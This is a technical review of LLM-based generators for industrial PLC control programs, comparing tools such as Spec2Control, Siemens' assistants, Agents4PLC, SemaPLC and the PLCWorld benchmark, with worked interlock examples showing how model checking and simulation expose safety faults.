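Koziolek and colleagues claim that Spec2Control saves 94 to 96% of the labour. They calculated the figure from estimates:

1. They assigned an average review time to each element of a diagram, such as one minute per connection. This gave between 19 and 115 minutes per section, with a median of 42.8.
2. They assumed that drawing a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as reviewing it, or 86 to 128 minutes.
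3. They allowed 5 minutes for correcting obvious errors in a generated diagram and nothing for generating it.
4. Five minutes is 5.8% of 86 minutes and 3.9% of 128 minutes, so the saving is 94.2 to 96.1%.

The calculation leaves out the review for correct meaning because engineers must do it whoever draws the diagram. This is fair for comparing drafting time, but it overstates the percentage saved on the whole job, because the review would add time to both totals.

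| Work included | By hand | With Spec2Control | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 86 to 128 min | 5 min | 94 to 96% |
| Drafting and one review | 128 to 171 min | 48 min | 63 to 72% |
| Drafting, adoption of the draft, and independent review | 128 to 171 min | 91 min | 29 to 47% |

The last row applies to a trip. It includes an assumed 43 minutes for the independent review and another 43 minutes for an engineer to study the generated draft before adopting it. An engineer who drew the diagram by hand would not need that study time. None of the rows includes time for testing or correcting errors in meaning.

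A saving of 29 to 47% is still worthwhile, but a manager who plans a project around the 95% figure may leave too little time for the review.

### ABB's argument for safety

Koziolek and colleagues did not run the diagrams against simulated sensors and valves, which they list among the study's weaknesses. To keep the diagrams safe, they rely on ABB's tested function blocks, tight limits on what the LLM can do with them, and the simulation and acceptance tests that plants already perform.

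Restricting the LLM to placing blocks, connecting them, setting numbers and writing glue logic prevents it from writing a faulty PID algorithm. Limited variability languages offer similar protection under IEC 61511. The engineering software also exposes many errors early, because it rejects block types that do not exist and connections between incompatible signals.

Using tested blocks doesn't prevent errors in the glue logic that connects them. In the example of the permissive that never blocks the acid, every OR and NOT function works correctly. The glue logic also varied slightly when the team repeated the runs, although the scores stayed stable. A good score from one run therefore gives little assurance about the interlocks in the next, so engineers have to review the diagram they intend to install.

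That leaves the acceptance tests, which would catch the faulty permissive if someone raised the simulated level to 95% and watched the acid valve. For logic in the basic process control system, where a plant can claim little or no risk reduction, such tests plus a careful review may be enough. An engineer could also give Spec2Control an SRS and a library of certified safety blocks to generate a trip, but Koziolek and colleagues did not test that use, so their results don't show whether it would work.

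### Commercial assistants and fail-safe programs

Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R also sell LLM assistants for controller programming. In 2025, Koziolek and colleagues described these as chat tools that focused on textual languages and had not been systematically tested on large projects. Siemens has since extended its range considerably.

Siemens' Engineering Copilot writes SCL, the company's version of Structured Text, and can also produce tests and documentation. In customer slides titled *Engineering Copilot TIA*, Isoketo (2026) promises that users need not be proficient in SCL. Siemens calls the generated code "production-ready" on a customer reference page, also titled *Engineering Copilot TIA*.

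The manual's guidance is more cautious than the slides. According to Antomatix's *Siemens engineering Copilot*, a summary on an automation blog, Siemens reminds users to check the syntax, meaning and safety of the generated SCL and leaves them responsible for validation. Someone who isn't proficient in SCL can't do this check, so the promise in the slides makes sense only if a colleague who knows the language reviews the code. Under the standard's competence requirements, that review would be needed for a trip program anyway.

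In April 2026, Siemens launched a more autonomous product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, after trials with more than 100 companies. It works directly on projects in TIA Portal, Siemens' engineering software, where it divides a task into steps, carries them out and evaluates its own results before an engineer reviews them. Siemens promises that work will be two to five times faster and "solution quality" up to 80% higher, but does not define that term. It also promises that the agent will meet "industrial standards for correctness, safety, and reliability", but does not name a standard or a safety integrity level.

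According to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, however, Siemens does not guarantee fully correct syntax or meaning in generated PLC code and tells engineers to check it. The agent can correct careless mistakes by evaluating its own work, but probably not a misread requirement.

Antomatix tried the agent on a conveyor program with a deliberate fault. The motor was supposed to run when there was a start command and no stop command, but the program lacked a NOT and required both commands at once. An operator would notice this on the first day because the conveyor would not start. The same error in a dormant reactor trip could stay hidden until the reactor overheated.

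Neither Isoketo's slides nor the launch statement covers fail-safe programs, the trip logic that runs in a safety controller, so a plant can't infer from them whether using the assistant for such programs is allowed. Safety programs are mostly graphical, but this no longer rules out using the assistant to write them. Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists ladder logic as well as SCL, and Antomatix adds that newer releases also handle function block diagrams. An engineer could therefore copy a generated diagram into a trip, which would then need the full checks of clause 12.

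The two Siemens products also differ in who controls the model version. Engineering Copilot customers set up their own GPT model on Microsoft's cloud and can keep the same version as long as Microsoft offers it. Siemens supplies Eigen as a cloud service, so customers probably have less control over updates, which would make Eigen harder to qualify as a tool.

Vendor staff divide the work in roughly the same way. A Siemens product manager quoted in *Siemens Engineering Copilot for TIA Portal automates PLC code and HMI setup* names standard function blocks and comments as the first target for automation. The manager expects skilled engineers to spend more of their time defining unusual cases and safety constraints, which are the parts a narrative is most likely to leave out.

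### What integrators report

Prism Systems, a system integrator (a company that builds and replaces control systems for plant owners), used Eigen in Siemens' trials to create, modify and import SCL within seconds. ANDRITZ Metals, which builds metal-processing plants, used it for code, documentation and faster troubleshooting. At a builder of automotive production lines, new engineers learned their way around a project in days instead of weeks. Siemens selected these customers, and their accounts are about speed, so they offer little evidence of how many faults the engineers had to correct.

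Prism's vice president of engineering, whom Siemens also quotes, expects AI to generate common control blocks but thinks developers are essential for writing good prompts and for the overall design of the process.

Migrations, which move a plant's programs from an old control system to a new one, are another large use of LLMs for integrators. TEC Systems Group's *Sorry, AI Won't Be Migrating Your Plant This Weekend* accepts that AI is already useful in migrations but rejects the idea that it will take over a whole project this year. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026), an article for the integrators' trade association, recommends using AI for the repetitive parts and keeping engineers responsible for validation and technical decisions. Brooks-Zak (2026) argues in *The Control Engineering Skills That Matter More as AI Capabilities Expand* that process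 knowledge becomes more important as AI does more of the programming.

A migration is easier to check than a program generated from a narrative, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Running the two side by side can expose differences, but recordings from normal operation may not include a high reactor level or a failed transmitter, so engineers have to add those cases by hand. If the old program had the faulty permissive, a new program that matched it perfectly would have it too.

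## Agents4PLC and SemaPLC, which check what they generate

Koziolek and colleagues left the plant's engineers to run Spec2Control's diagrams and find the faults. Other research groups have built generators that compile, run or formally check each program and repair it before an engineer sees it. Several of these generators use model checking, in which a computer examines every state that a model of the program can reach and reports any that violate a given property.

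### Model checking a ten-line interlock

Suppose a tank has a high-level switch. When the level gets high, the program must close the feed valve, stop the feed pump and sound an alarm. The valve must then stay closed until an operator presses reset. An LLM writes this in Structured Text:

```
IF Reset THEN
    Blocked := FALSE;
END_IF;
IF LevelHigh AND NOT WasHigh THEN
    Blocked := TRUE;
END_IF;
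WasHigh := LevelHigh;
FeedValve := FeedRequest AND NOT Blocked;   (* TRUE opens the valve *)
FeedPump := FeedValve;
Alarm := Blocked;
```

`WasHigh` stores the level signal from the previous scan, so the program blocks the feed at the moment the level becomes high. When an engineer tests the program by switching the level signal on, the valve closes. It stays closed when the level falls and opens after a reset, so the program passes.

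A model checker treats the program as a set of states with steps between them. The program carries only the values of `Blocked` and `WasHigh` from one scan to the next, and these have four combinations. The three inputs have eight combinations on each scan, which makes 32 cases. The checker starts with both stored values at FALSE and checks every case it can reach from there.

The engineer wants to know whether the feed valve is closed whenever the level is high. For the checker, this becomes a statement about the end of each scan: if `LevelHigh` is TRUE, `FeedValve` is FALSE. The statement is false in three of the 32 cases. The checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads from the starting state to a violation. Here `FeedRequest` is TRUE throughout:

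| Scan | LevelHigh | Reset | Blocked after the scan | Feed valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | Closed |
| 2 | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | Open |

In the second scan, the operator presses reset while the tank is still full. The valve opens and the tank keeps filling, because the program will not block the feed again until the level has fallen and risen. The engineer's test missed this because it included a reset only after the level had fallen.

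Deleting `AND NOT WasHigh` fixes the program, which then blocks the feed on every scan with a high level, whatever the operator presses. The checker goes through all the cases again and finds no violation, which proves the property for this model of the program.

An engineer could have written out 32 cases by hand, but 30 Boolean variables have more than a billion combinations. Model checkers such as nuXmv therefore use symbolic methods that handle large groups of states together. Even so, the number of states can grow until a check takes too long to finish.

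### A property that passes because nothing triggers it

Suppose the tank has a level transmitter instead of a switch. The program limits the reading to between 0 and 100% and sets `LevelHigh` to TRUE when the reading is above 100%, although the specification says 90%. `LevelHigh` is therefore always FALSE, so the interlock will never act. The property still passes the check, because it can be violated only when `LevelHigh` is TRUE.

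An engineer can catch this by also checking the property that `LevelHigh` is never TRUE. This check should fail and produce a counterexample showing how the level signal can become high. If it passes, the first result is meaningless. The engineer can also write the original property in terms of the transmitter reading, so that it does not depend on a value the program has miscalculated.

Writing properties precisely takes some skill. To make it easier, NASA's *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Program* (2023) connects CERN's PLCverif, which checks PLC programs, with NASA's FRET, which lets engineers write formal requirements in structured natural language.

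### What the program model leaves out

The model in this example leaves out the tank, so the level signal can take either value on any scan. The checker therefore covers plant behaviour that nobody has foreseen, but it can also return impossible counterexamples, such as a tank that is full on one scan and empty on the next. Engineers exclude these with assumptions about the inputs, but a wrong assumption can hide a real fault. If the engineer had assumed that operators press reset only when the level is low, the checker would have passed the faulty interlock.

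The property doesn't cover sensor or valve failures either. `LevelHigh` comes from a switch, and if that switch sticks at FALSE, the tank can overflow without violating the property. Setting `FeedValve` to FALSE only commands the valve to close, so the property can hold even if the valve has seized open.

This model also counts scans instead of seconds, so it can't show that the feed stops within five seconds. The stopping time depends on the cycle time, the valve and any timers in the program. Timers are hard for some checkers to handle, as SemaPLC's results show.

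### From checking the design to checking the code

Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) built an early system, *LLM4PLC*, at the University of California, Irvine, with Siemens. It repeatedly checks the LLM's code with both a compiler and a model checker. The LLM plans the program as a set of states and transitions and then writes it in Siemens' version of Structured Text. The compiler's errors go back to the LLM one at a time, because later errors often follow from the first. The model checker nuXmv then looks for violations, and an engineer can give feedback between rounds.

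According to the work's summary, the success rate rose from 47% to 72%. The final figure in the detailed results is 72.5%, because the model Code Llama 34B, after extra training on PLC code, produced a program that compiled for 29 of 40 test files. This figure doesn't measure how many of the 29 programs did what they were supposed to do.

Many programs compile but still behave wrongly. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 301 tasks with four generation methods. After every scan, they compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program. About 84% of all attempts compiled, but only 72% both compiled and matched the reference, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled failed.

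Another weakness of LLM4PLC is that the LLM writes the Structured Text program and the model that nuXmv checks separately, so the two may not match. In the tank example, the LLM could use `WasHigh` in the program but leave it out of the model. The model would pass, and the real valve would still open on a full tank.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, describe this as checking the design and set out to check the code itself. Their system divides the work among five agents:

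- A retrieval agent collects relevant documents and example programs.
- A planning agent writes several plans and ranks them.
- A coding agent turns the best plan into Structured Text.
- A validation agent compiles the program and has it formally checked.
- A debugging agent proposes repairs when either check fails.

If repeated repairs don't help, the system moves on to the next plan. The validation agent can use PLCverif for the formal check, which translates the generated program into a model by fixed rules. A fault like the one with `WasHigh` therefore also appears in the model, where the checker can find it.

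With GPT-4o, all 23 programs in the original tests compiled, but only 10 passed the formal check. For comparison, Liu and colleagues automated LLM4PLC, and at most two of its programs passed the check with the same model. The models tested are now old, and the comparison was not entirely fair because LLM4PLC normally has an engineer's help.

The harder problem is that if the user supplies no properties, an LLM in Agents4PLC writes them from the request, industry standards and general safety requirements. Suppose it misreads the tank's specification to mean that a reset should always restore the feed. It could write the faulty program and a property that makes an exception for resets, and the model checker would correctly report that the program satisfies the property.

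In *AutoPLC* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues addressed the differences between vendors' versions of Structured Text. Their system looks up the vendor's functions and tests each program in the vendor's engineering software. Its programs compiled for more than 90% of 914 tasks, at $0.13 per task. On the 23 tasks from Agents4PLC, 78% of its programs passed the formal check.

### SemaPLC's completion gate

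SemaPLC, first posted in August 2026, comes from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, start from two problems in industrial practice. New logic has to fit into an existing project, and an edit made after a test can make the result of that test meaningless. Their system works as follows:

1. It retrieves the project's variable names, the interfaces of its function blocks and its build rules. The LLM then writes only the requested logic and reuses those names.
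2. The LLM reviews the logic against a checklist that developers wrote. The items include whether something sets every output, whether the logic goes to a safe state when a sensor fails, and whether a bypass can defeat a permissive.
3. A compiler builds the whole project with the new logic in it.
4. The system loads a test copy into a running software controller, forces inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The LLM works out the tests and the expected outputs from the written requirement.
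5. A completion gate accepts the program only if every required check has passed. It compares each reported pass with the log and treats any pass that the log doesn't support as unchecked.
6. When a check fails, the LLM repairs the program, with at most two repair attempts per check. If the attempts run out, the system reports the task as incomplete and lists the unresolved checks.

Any edit to the program cancels every earlier verdict, including those for checks that the edit does not seem to affect. Tu and colleagues chose this rule so that nobody has to rely on the LLM to judge which results still hold. Edits do not reset the count of repair attempts, so the LLM can't get more attempts by changing the program.

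Before delivery, the system also checks that no test addresses remain in the file, that the log shows a live run with forced inputs, and that the file's hash matches that of the last version that compiled. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character changes it.

A test case from a coking plant shows why live runs are useful. The narrative specifies a set point of 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter fails, with the failure taking priority. SemaPLC's first version of the logic compiled but used one value for both conditions. When the system forced a low flow, the output was 2,500 instead of 500. The LLM corrected the logic, and the repeated checks passed.

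Agents4PLC's program for the same task also compiled, but Tu and colleagues read it and found that when both conditions hold, a later line overwrites the value for a failed transmitter. Both are quite likely to hold at once in practice, because a transmitter that fails at the bottom of its range also seems to show a low flow.

### Results with seven models

Tu and colleagues compared SemaPLC with the three earlier systems on two sets of tasks, running each system with seven language models. The first set has 117 small programs from a later version of the Agents4PLC benchmark. A program counts as a "verified pass" if PLCverif and nuXmv confirm at least 80% of its properties. The systems have no access to these properties while generating the program.

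The second set has 65 tasks adapted from Spec2Control's narratives, each inside an existing project. The dynamic score is the percentage of output signals that match those of a hidden reference program in up to six scenarios. A program that doesn't build or run scores zero.

| System | Verified pass, 117 tasks | Built within the project, 65 tasks | Dynamic score, 65 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 58.7% | 22.4 |
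| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 81.5% | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 71.2% | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 89.4% | 52.2 |

These are averages over the seven models. SemaPLC had the highest verified-pass rate and dynamic score with each model, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5.5, its best model, SemaPLC passed 96 of the 117 tasks and AutoPLC passed 93. SemaPLC's dynamic score was 65.4, compared with 63.6 for Agents4PLC. Tu and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

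The checks help weaker models far more than stronger ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 34.2% of the 117 tasks without SemaPLC's tools and instructions and 67.5% with them. The newest models' scores would probably rise less than the average, but a plant would still need the records that the checks produce.

Tu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to find out which checks matter most, adding them one at a time on the 65 project tasks:

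| Checks in use | Dynamic score | Checks where the program did not build or run | Wrong output values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 33.4% | 2.1% |
| Review against the checklist | 30.3 | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Review and compiler | 43.7 | 19.7% | 16.6% |
| Review, compiler and live runs | 54.1 | 3.3% | 24.4% |

The live runs added 10.4 points to the score. Over the same step, the share of checks lost to programs that did not build or run fell by 16.4 percentage points, so much of the gain may come from getting more programs to run. Wrong values became more common as the score improved because more programs ran far enough to produce values.

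For protection logic, the wrong values deserve the most attention. With all checks in use, 17.3% of the comparisons gave a wrong value when an input went past its limit, compared with 7.1% in normal operation. The logic isn't necessarily worse beyond the limits, since there may have been more tests there, but those are the conditions in which a trip has to work. The score also leaves out outputs whose names mark them as alarms or fault signals, so a program could lose every alarm without lowering its score.

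### The 45% saving at KUKA

KUKA's iiQWorks engineering software also uses the technology. Tu and colleagues report that engineers who used the agent on several internal projects needed 45% less time on average to develop PLC programs. A typical custom project takes about one person-month of programming and debugging, so the saving would be roughly two weeks.

The figure comes from the projects' own reports, and Tu and colleagues don't explain how the projects measured the time or what they compared it with. The August abstract of *SemaPLC* mentioned neither KUKA nor the 45%. In the one case described in detail, a team finished its code in a day, before on-site commissioning had begun, so the day doesn't include any time spent correcting faults on site. The account doesn't mention safety functions, and it leaves final acceptance to plant-specific tests and commissioning led by engineers.

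For this internal work, the company runs two DeepSeek models on its own computers to keep customers' project data in-house. This also lets it keep using the same version of each model.

### A verified pass and a safety instrumented function

The 117 tasks have 607 properties, or about five each. A program with five properties can violate one and still reach the 80% needed for a verified pass. Suppose the tank interlock has these five:

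1. The valve opens on request when nothing blocks the feed.
2. The pump stops whenever the valve is closed.
3. The alarm sounds while the feed is blocked.
4. A blocked feed stays blocked until someone presses reset.
5. The valve is closed whenever the level is high.

The faulty version of the program satisfies the first four properties and violates the fifth. It would count as a verified pass, although the interlock exists to enforce the fifth property. If the interlock were a safety instrumented function (SIF), engineers would have to show that the program meets every requirement in its safety requirements specification (SRS). The results do not show how many of SemaPLC's programs satisfied all of their properties.

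The measure can also be too strict, because a property counts as failed when the checker reaches no verdict. Tu and colleagues examined how often this happens in a separate pool of 1,293 programs. Among programs without timers or decimal numbers, the checker reached no verdict on 24.3% of the properties. For the 32 programs with an on-delay timer, which waits a set time before switching an output on, the checker reached no verdict on any of their 174 properties.

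That gap affects ordinary trips. For example, a reactor trip might use such a timer to ignore temperature spikes shorter than a second, and this set-up could not verify that trip. Engineers would need to use a checker that handles timers or test the trip on the real controller.

The properties themselves were often faulty. When PLC engineers reviewed the benchmark, they found defects in the reference checks of 43 of the 117 tasks, or 37%. After further review, the team revised 53 tasks and scored all the systems on the repaired set. Some of the defects would have passed bad programs and others would have failed good ones:

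| Type of defect | Example for the tank | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | The property uses 95% where the requirement says 90% | An interlock that acts too late passes |
| Tautology | "The valve is open or closed" | Every program passes |
| Contradiction | At high level, one property wants the valve open and another wants it closed | No program can satisfy both |
| Duplicate | The same property appears twice | One requirement counts double |

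According to Liu and colleagues, people had written and verified the specifications of the original 23 tasks. Even in that set, 10 of the 101 properties were "trivial", because they tested assertions that the reference programs did not contain. Scores published before the repair, including AutoPLC's 78%, may therefore be too high or too low. A plant that formally checks a trip has to review its list of properties as carefully as the SRS, since a model checker will not flag a bad property.

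### How often the gate is wrong

Chen and colleagues tested SemaPLC's gate independently. They ran its published software with GPT-4o on their 301 tasks and compared the resulting programs with hidden reference programs. Of these programs, 138 (46%) were right. The gate accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were right and six were wrong. It also rejected 42 programs that were right.

Acceptance therefore raised the chance that a program was right from 46% to 92%. The gate is a useful filter for everyday logic that an engineer will test again, and a newer model would probably do better than GPT-4o. But about one accepted program in twelve still contained an error that the gate had missed, so an engineer could not skip any of the usual verification for a trip.

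Tests written by a language model are one possible source of such mistakes. Chen and colleagues studied these tests in their own generator, where the model writes them before any code. They ran 138 sets of tests on correct reference programs, and 63 sets reported at least one failure. They also made small changes to the correct programs, such as replacing one comparison with another. The sets that had accepted the correct program missed the change in 27% of the trials.

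Writing the tests first keeps the model from fitting them to the code, but a misread requirement can still affect both. Tu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SemaPLC.

A test can also miss a fault by checking outputs at the wrong moment. Of 157 programs with known faults, Chen and colleagues would have missed 34 if they had compared outputs only on every fifth scan, and 98 if they had compared only the last scan of each scenario. In one program, a light came on one scan late because the code called a timer before giving it the current sensor signal. A delay of one 500-millisecond scan may be acceptable for a reactor trip, but somebody has to compare it with the response time in the SRS. SemaPLC can record every scan, though its benchmark scores use sampled outputs.

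All these tests compare a program's outputs with expected values. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran adapted versions of the four systems against simulated equipment and found no consistent gain over asking a model for the program directly.

### The gate as configuration control

Configuration control means knowing exactly which version of a program engineers tested, approved and installed. SemaPLC comes closer to what safety standards require here than in any other area, because its gate ties every test result to one version of the program.

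| Requirement for a trip program | What SemaPLC provides | What a plant would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Records identify the tested version | A hash that links the delivered file to its last successful build | Versions of the SRS, the language model, the block library and the test tools |
| Engineers analyse each change and verify the affected parts again | Cancellation of every verdict, followed by a repeat of all checks | Analysis of effects outside the program, such as on operators or other trips |
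| Records include passed and failed tests | A log that must support every reported pass | The names of the people responsible |
| A competent person outside the development reviews the program | Nothing comparable | The review itself |

The gate's rule for repeating checks is stricter than clause 12 of IEC 61511, which lets engineers work out what a change affects and retest only that. The stricter rule is practical because the checks are automatic. SemaPLC took about six minutes for a typical project task, including generation and repairs.

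The hash shows that the delivered file is the one that compiled, but the live run used a test copy with extra code for forcing inputs. Only the log links that copy to the delivered file. A run on a software controller also does not replace the required test on the actual hardware.

The published procedure cancels an accepted result only when someone edits the program, so the result stands even if the vendor later updates a function block or an engineer changes the SRS. A plant could fix this by including the SRS and the library files in the hash. Lowering the reactor's trip limit from 110 °C to 105 °C in the SRS would then reopen every check, even if nobody had edited the program yet.

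## PLCWorld, which runs generated programs against a simulated plant

PLCWorld, which Kim and colleagues at Dongguk University and MOAI Technologies published in October 2026, tests generated programs on simulated equipment that responds to the program's actions, as a real plant does. In a plant, when the program closes a valve, the level stops rising some seconds later, and the transmitter reports the new level to the program. SemaPLC instead forces the inputs to chosen values during testing, so the sensor readings never depend on what the program has just done.

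### A lift that rises without its workpiece

Suppose a machine has to grip a workpiece and then lift it. An LLM writes this:

```
IF Start THEN
    Grip := TRUE;
END_IF;
Wait(IN := Grip, PT := T#150MS);
Lift := Wait.Q;
```

`Wait` is a timer that sets `Wait.Q` to TRUE 150 milliseconds after the program tells the gripper to close. In one of PLCWorld's easy tasks, the gripper may take 100 to 200 milliseconds to close. The program works if the gripper takes 120 milliseconds, but if it takes 180, the lift starts too early and leaves the workpiece behind. The commands come in the right order in both cases, so the program would pass a test that checks only their order.

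A wait of 250 milliseconds would cover the specified range, but the lift would still rise empty if low air pressure slowed the gripper. It is safer to start the lift when a sensor shows that the gripper is holding the workpiece. The generated reactor trip had the same weakness, because it never checked whether its feed valve had closed.

### How the simulation works

PLCWorld repeats three steps for every scan:

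1. The program reads the current sensor values, calculates its outputs and stores whatever it needs for the next scan.
2. The simulator advances the equipment by one scan interval under those outputs. The gripper may be only half closed at the end of it.
3. The simulator works out new sensor values from the new state of the equipment and passes them to the program.

External start signals and job requests follow a script. A workpiece passes from one device to another only when the devices and the workpiece are in the right state, so a gripper that closes in the wrong place picks up nothing. The simulator does not calculate contact forces or how parts bend.

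The LLM receives a written specification that gives the meaning of every signal, the device response times, the deadline and the safety rules. It doesn't see the exact test conditions.

### Task Success, Safety Violation and Execution Gap

A case is one program running under one set of conditions, such as a slow gripper or a different starting position. It counts as a Task Success if the equipment reaches the required state before the deadline, with all required events in the right order, and stays there as long as the task requires. The simulation keeps running after the program signals that it has finished, so the case fails if the equipment drops the workpiece a moment later.

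A Safety Violation is any breach of the task's safety rules, such as conflicting commands or a movement that an interlock should have blocked. It stays on the record even if the equipment recovers. The two results are separate, as the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show. It wrote each program three times in a single step, which gave 1,419 cases. In 1,393 of them the program passed a first check and ran:

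| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 873 | 16 |
| Task failed | 289 | 215 |

The Execution Gap is the share of cases in which the program passed the first check but went wrong in either of these ways. For GPT-5.5, it is (16 + 289 + 215) / 1,393, or 37.33%.

This first check reads the program and confirms only that it has the right structure, declares the right signals and uses no unsupported language features. The team did not use the open-source compiler MATIEC instead because the team's version of it rejected 31 of the benchmark's own 100 reference programs. A stricter check would probably not have narrowed the gap much. Of the 452 cases in which AutoPLC's programs had compiled in CODESYS, a widely used programming environment, 179 (40%) still went wrong.

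### The tasks and the checks on them

PLCWorld has 100 tasks, half of them in motion control and half in material handling. Kim and colleagues studied 2,201 industrial project files and related documents, took recurring control problems from them and built new tasks around these. Together the tasks have 473 combinations of task and conditions, at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Tasks | What depends on what | Example |
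|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | Steps within one basic function | Push one product out of a pocket and retract the pusher |
| Medium | 40 | Several functions of one job | Prepare a product and drop it into a moving pocket |
| Hard | 30 | Separate jobs that share equipment or space | Assemble, inspect and rework products on one rotating table |

Four practitioners, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed all the specifications, and the team revised 18 of them. The practitioners did not see the evaluation rules, so the team tested the rules by running programs. A correct reference program succeeded in all 473 cases. The rules also accepted 72 correct programs that solved tasks in other ways, which matters because a benchmark that recognises only one solution would reject other correct programs. The team also wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults, and each one triggered the rule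 it was meant to break.

These checks are better than those in the original Agents4PLC benchmark, which has many faulty properties. However, the same team produced both the rules and the faulty programs, so the programs cover only mistakes the team had thought of.

### Results for six models

The success rates below combine both kinds of task. The violation rates count only programs that ran.

| Model | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Violations, hard motion | Violations, hard handling | Execution Gap |
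|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.96% | 84.09% | 24.51% | 65.12% | 32.24% | 37.33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% | 75.0% | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 54.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% | 72.5% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 57.1% | 87.7% |

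GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are too close overall to rank. GPT-5.5 finished 62% of all cases without a violation, and Gemini finished 57%. Gemini had a smaller Execution Gap, but only 82% of its cases passed the first check, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 231 cases, 202 of them on hard tasks. The hard tasks require a program to keep two jobs from conflicting over a shared shuttle or table, but they also have far more signals. In motion control, they average about 128, compared with 9 in the easy tasks. The drop in success therefore can't be attributed to shared equipment alone.

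A single reactor trip, with one temperature and one valve, is more like PLCWorld's easy tasks than its hard ones, but GPT-5.5 still failed in 51 of 318 easy cases. A burner start-up or a set of batch reactors that share a feed line is closer to the hard tasks.

Slowness did not cause most of the failures. Doubling the time allowed for finishing led to success in only 45 of the 2,429 cases that had missed a deadline, although some of these cases also had shorter deadlines within the task that were not extended.

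A low violation rate can mean that a program did very little. On medium handling tasks, GPT-4o's programs broke no safety rules but succeeded in only 1% of cases. Factory machinery is mostly safe when it stands still, so the rules mainly forbid wrong movements. A reactor that loses cooling, however, needs an operator or a safety system to act, so a trip that did nothing would be dangerous.

### The four workflows again

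LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC all check and repair the programs they generate, so one would expect them to do better than a single direct request to the model. Kim and colleagues adapted each system to PLCWorld, ran it once per task with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with one of the three direct runs. They counted tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on a sample of 18 tasks.

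| Method | Success, all 473 cases | Success, 170 hard cases | Execution Gap | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 61.1% | 27.1% | 39.2% | 12,000 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 25.9% | 40.7% | 31,000 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 17.1% | 44.3% | 48,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 10.6% | 45.5% | 524,000 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 11.8% | 48.8% | 73,000 |

All four differences in overall success could be due to chance. SemaPLC and Agents4PLC did worse than the average of the three direct runs by more than the choice of tasks would explain, but it is unknown how much their own results would vary between runs.

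The comparison puts the workflows at a disadvantage in some ways. The team had to rebuild Agents4PLC from its paper because the published software was incomplete, and LLM4PLC ran without the engineer who normally guides it. The model checker had a two-minute limit for each check in LLM4PLC and for each program version in Agents4PLC. It timed out on 63 LLM4PLC tasks and 69 Agents4PLC tasks. A longer limit might not have helped much, since 61 of the 63 LLM4PLC models that timed out still had not finished after five minutes.

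However, a second retest supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues ran three of the workflows on their 301 tasks, without the formal checks. With GPT-5.5, a direct request succeeded on 84.4% of the tasks, and the three workflows succeeded on 83.7 to 85.1%. Chen and colleagues' own method generates five programs, repairs those that don't compile and picks one by running tests. It raised the average success rate over eight models from 74.6% to 83.3%, but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.3 percentage points.

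These results also fit Tu and colleagues' report that SemaPLC had a large lead with weak models and a small one with GPT-5.5. Compilers and simple tests mostly catch mistakes that a strong model no longer makes. The remaining mistakes concern how the equipment behaves, and none of the four workflows could run its program against PLCWorld's simulator before submitting it.

### What the workflows' own verdicts were worth

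PLCWorld also recorded each workflow's verdict on its final program, so the verdict can be compared with what happened in the simulated plant.

| Workflow's verdict | Programs | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agents4PLC: properties verified | 11 | 37 of 40 |
| Agents4PLC: a property still violated | 14 | 49 of 53 |
| Agents4PLC: checker out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 |
| AutoPLC: program compiled | 94 | 289 of 452 |
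| SemaPLC: own checks passed | 89 | 242 of 414 |

Programs that violated their own properties succeeded about 92% of the time, as did programs that satisfied them. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different tasks, but it suggests that many of the violated properties were wrong or stricter than the task required. Rejecting every program with a violated property would have discarded many working programs.

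SemaPLC's checks are more worrying for protection logic, because 81 of the 414 cases with programs that had passed them broke a safety rule. Chen and colleagues' figure of 92% for SemaPLC's accepted programs came from smaller tasks, which had a median of two inputs and 29 lines of code, and no equipment that could respond late or drop anything.

### Receipt before release

The three failures among Agents4PLC's 40 verified cases all belong to one program. The other ten verified programs succeeded under every condition.

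The task is easy. A gripper holds a workpiece and has to release it onto a receiver that is ready for it. A sensor on the receiver, here called `Received`, confirms that the workpiece has arrived. Simplified, the generated program does this:

```
IF Start AND Received THEN
    Grip := FALSE;   (* opens the gripper *)
END_IF;
```

The LLM had taken the signal to mean that the receiver was ready. But `Received` can become TRUE only after the gripper has let go, and the gripper lets go only when `Received` is TRUE. The gripper stayed closed for the whole run of 1,600 scans in all three conditions.

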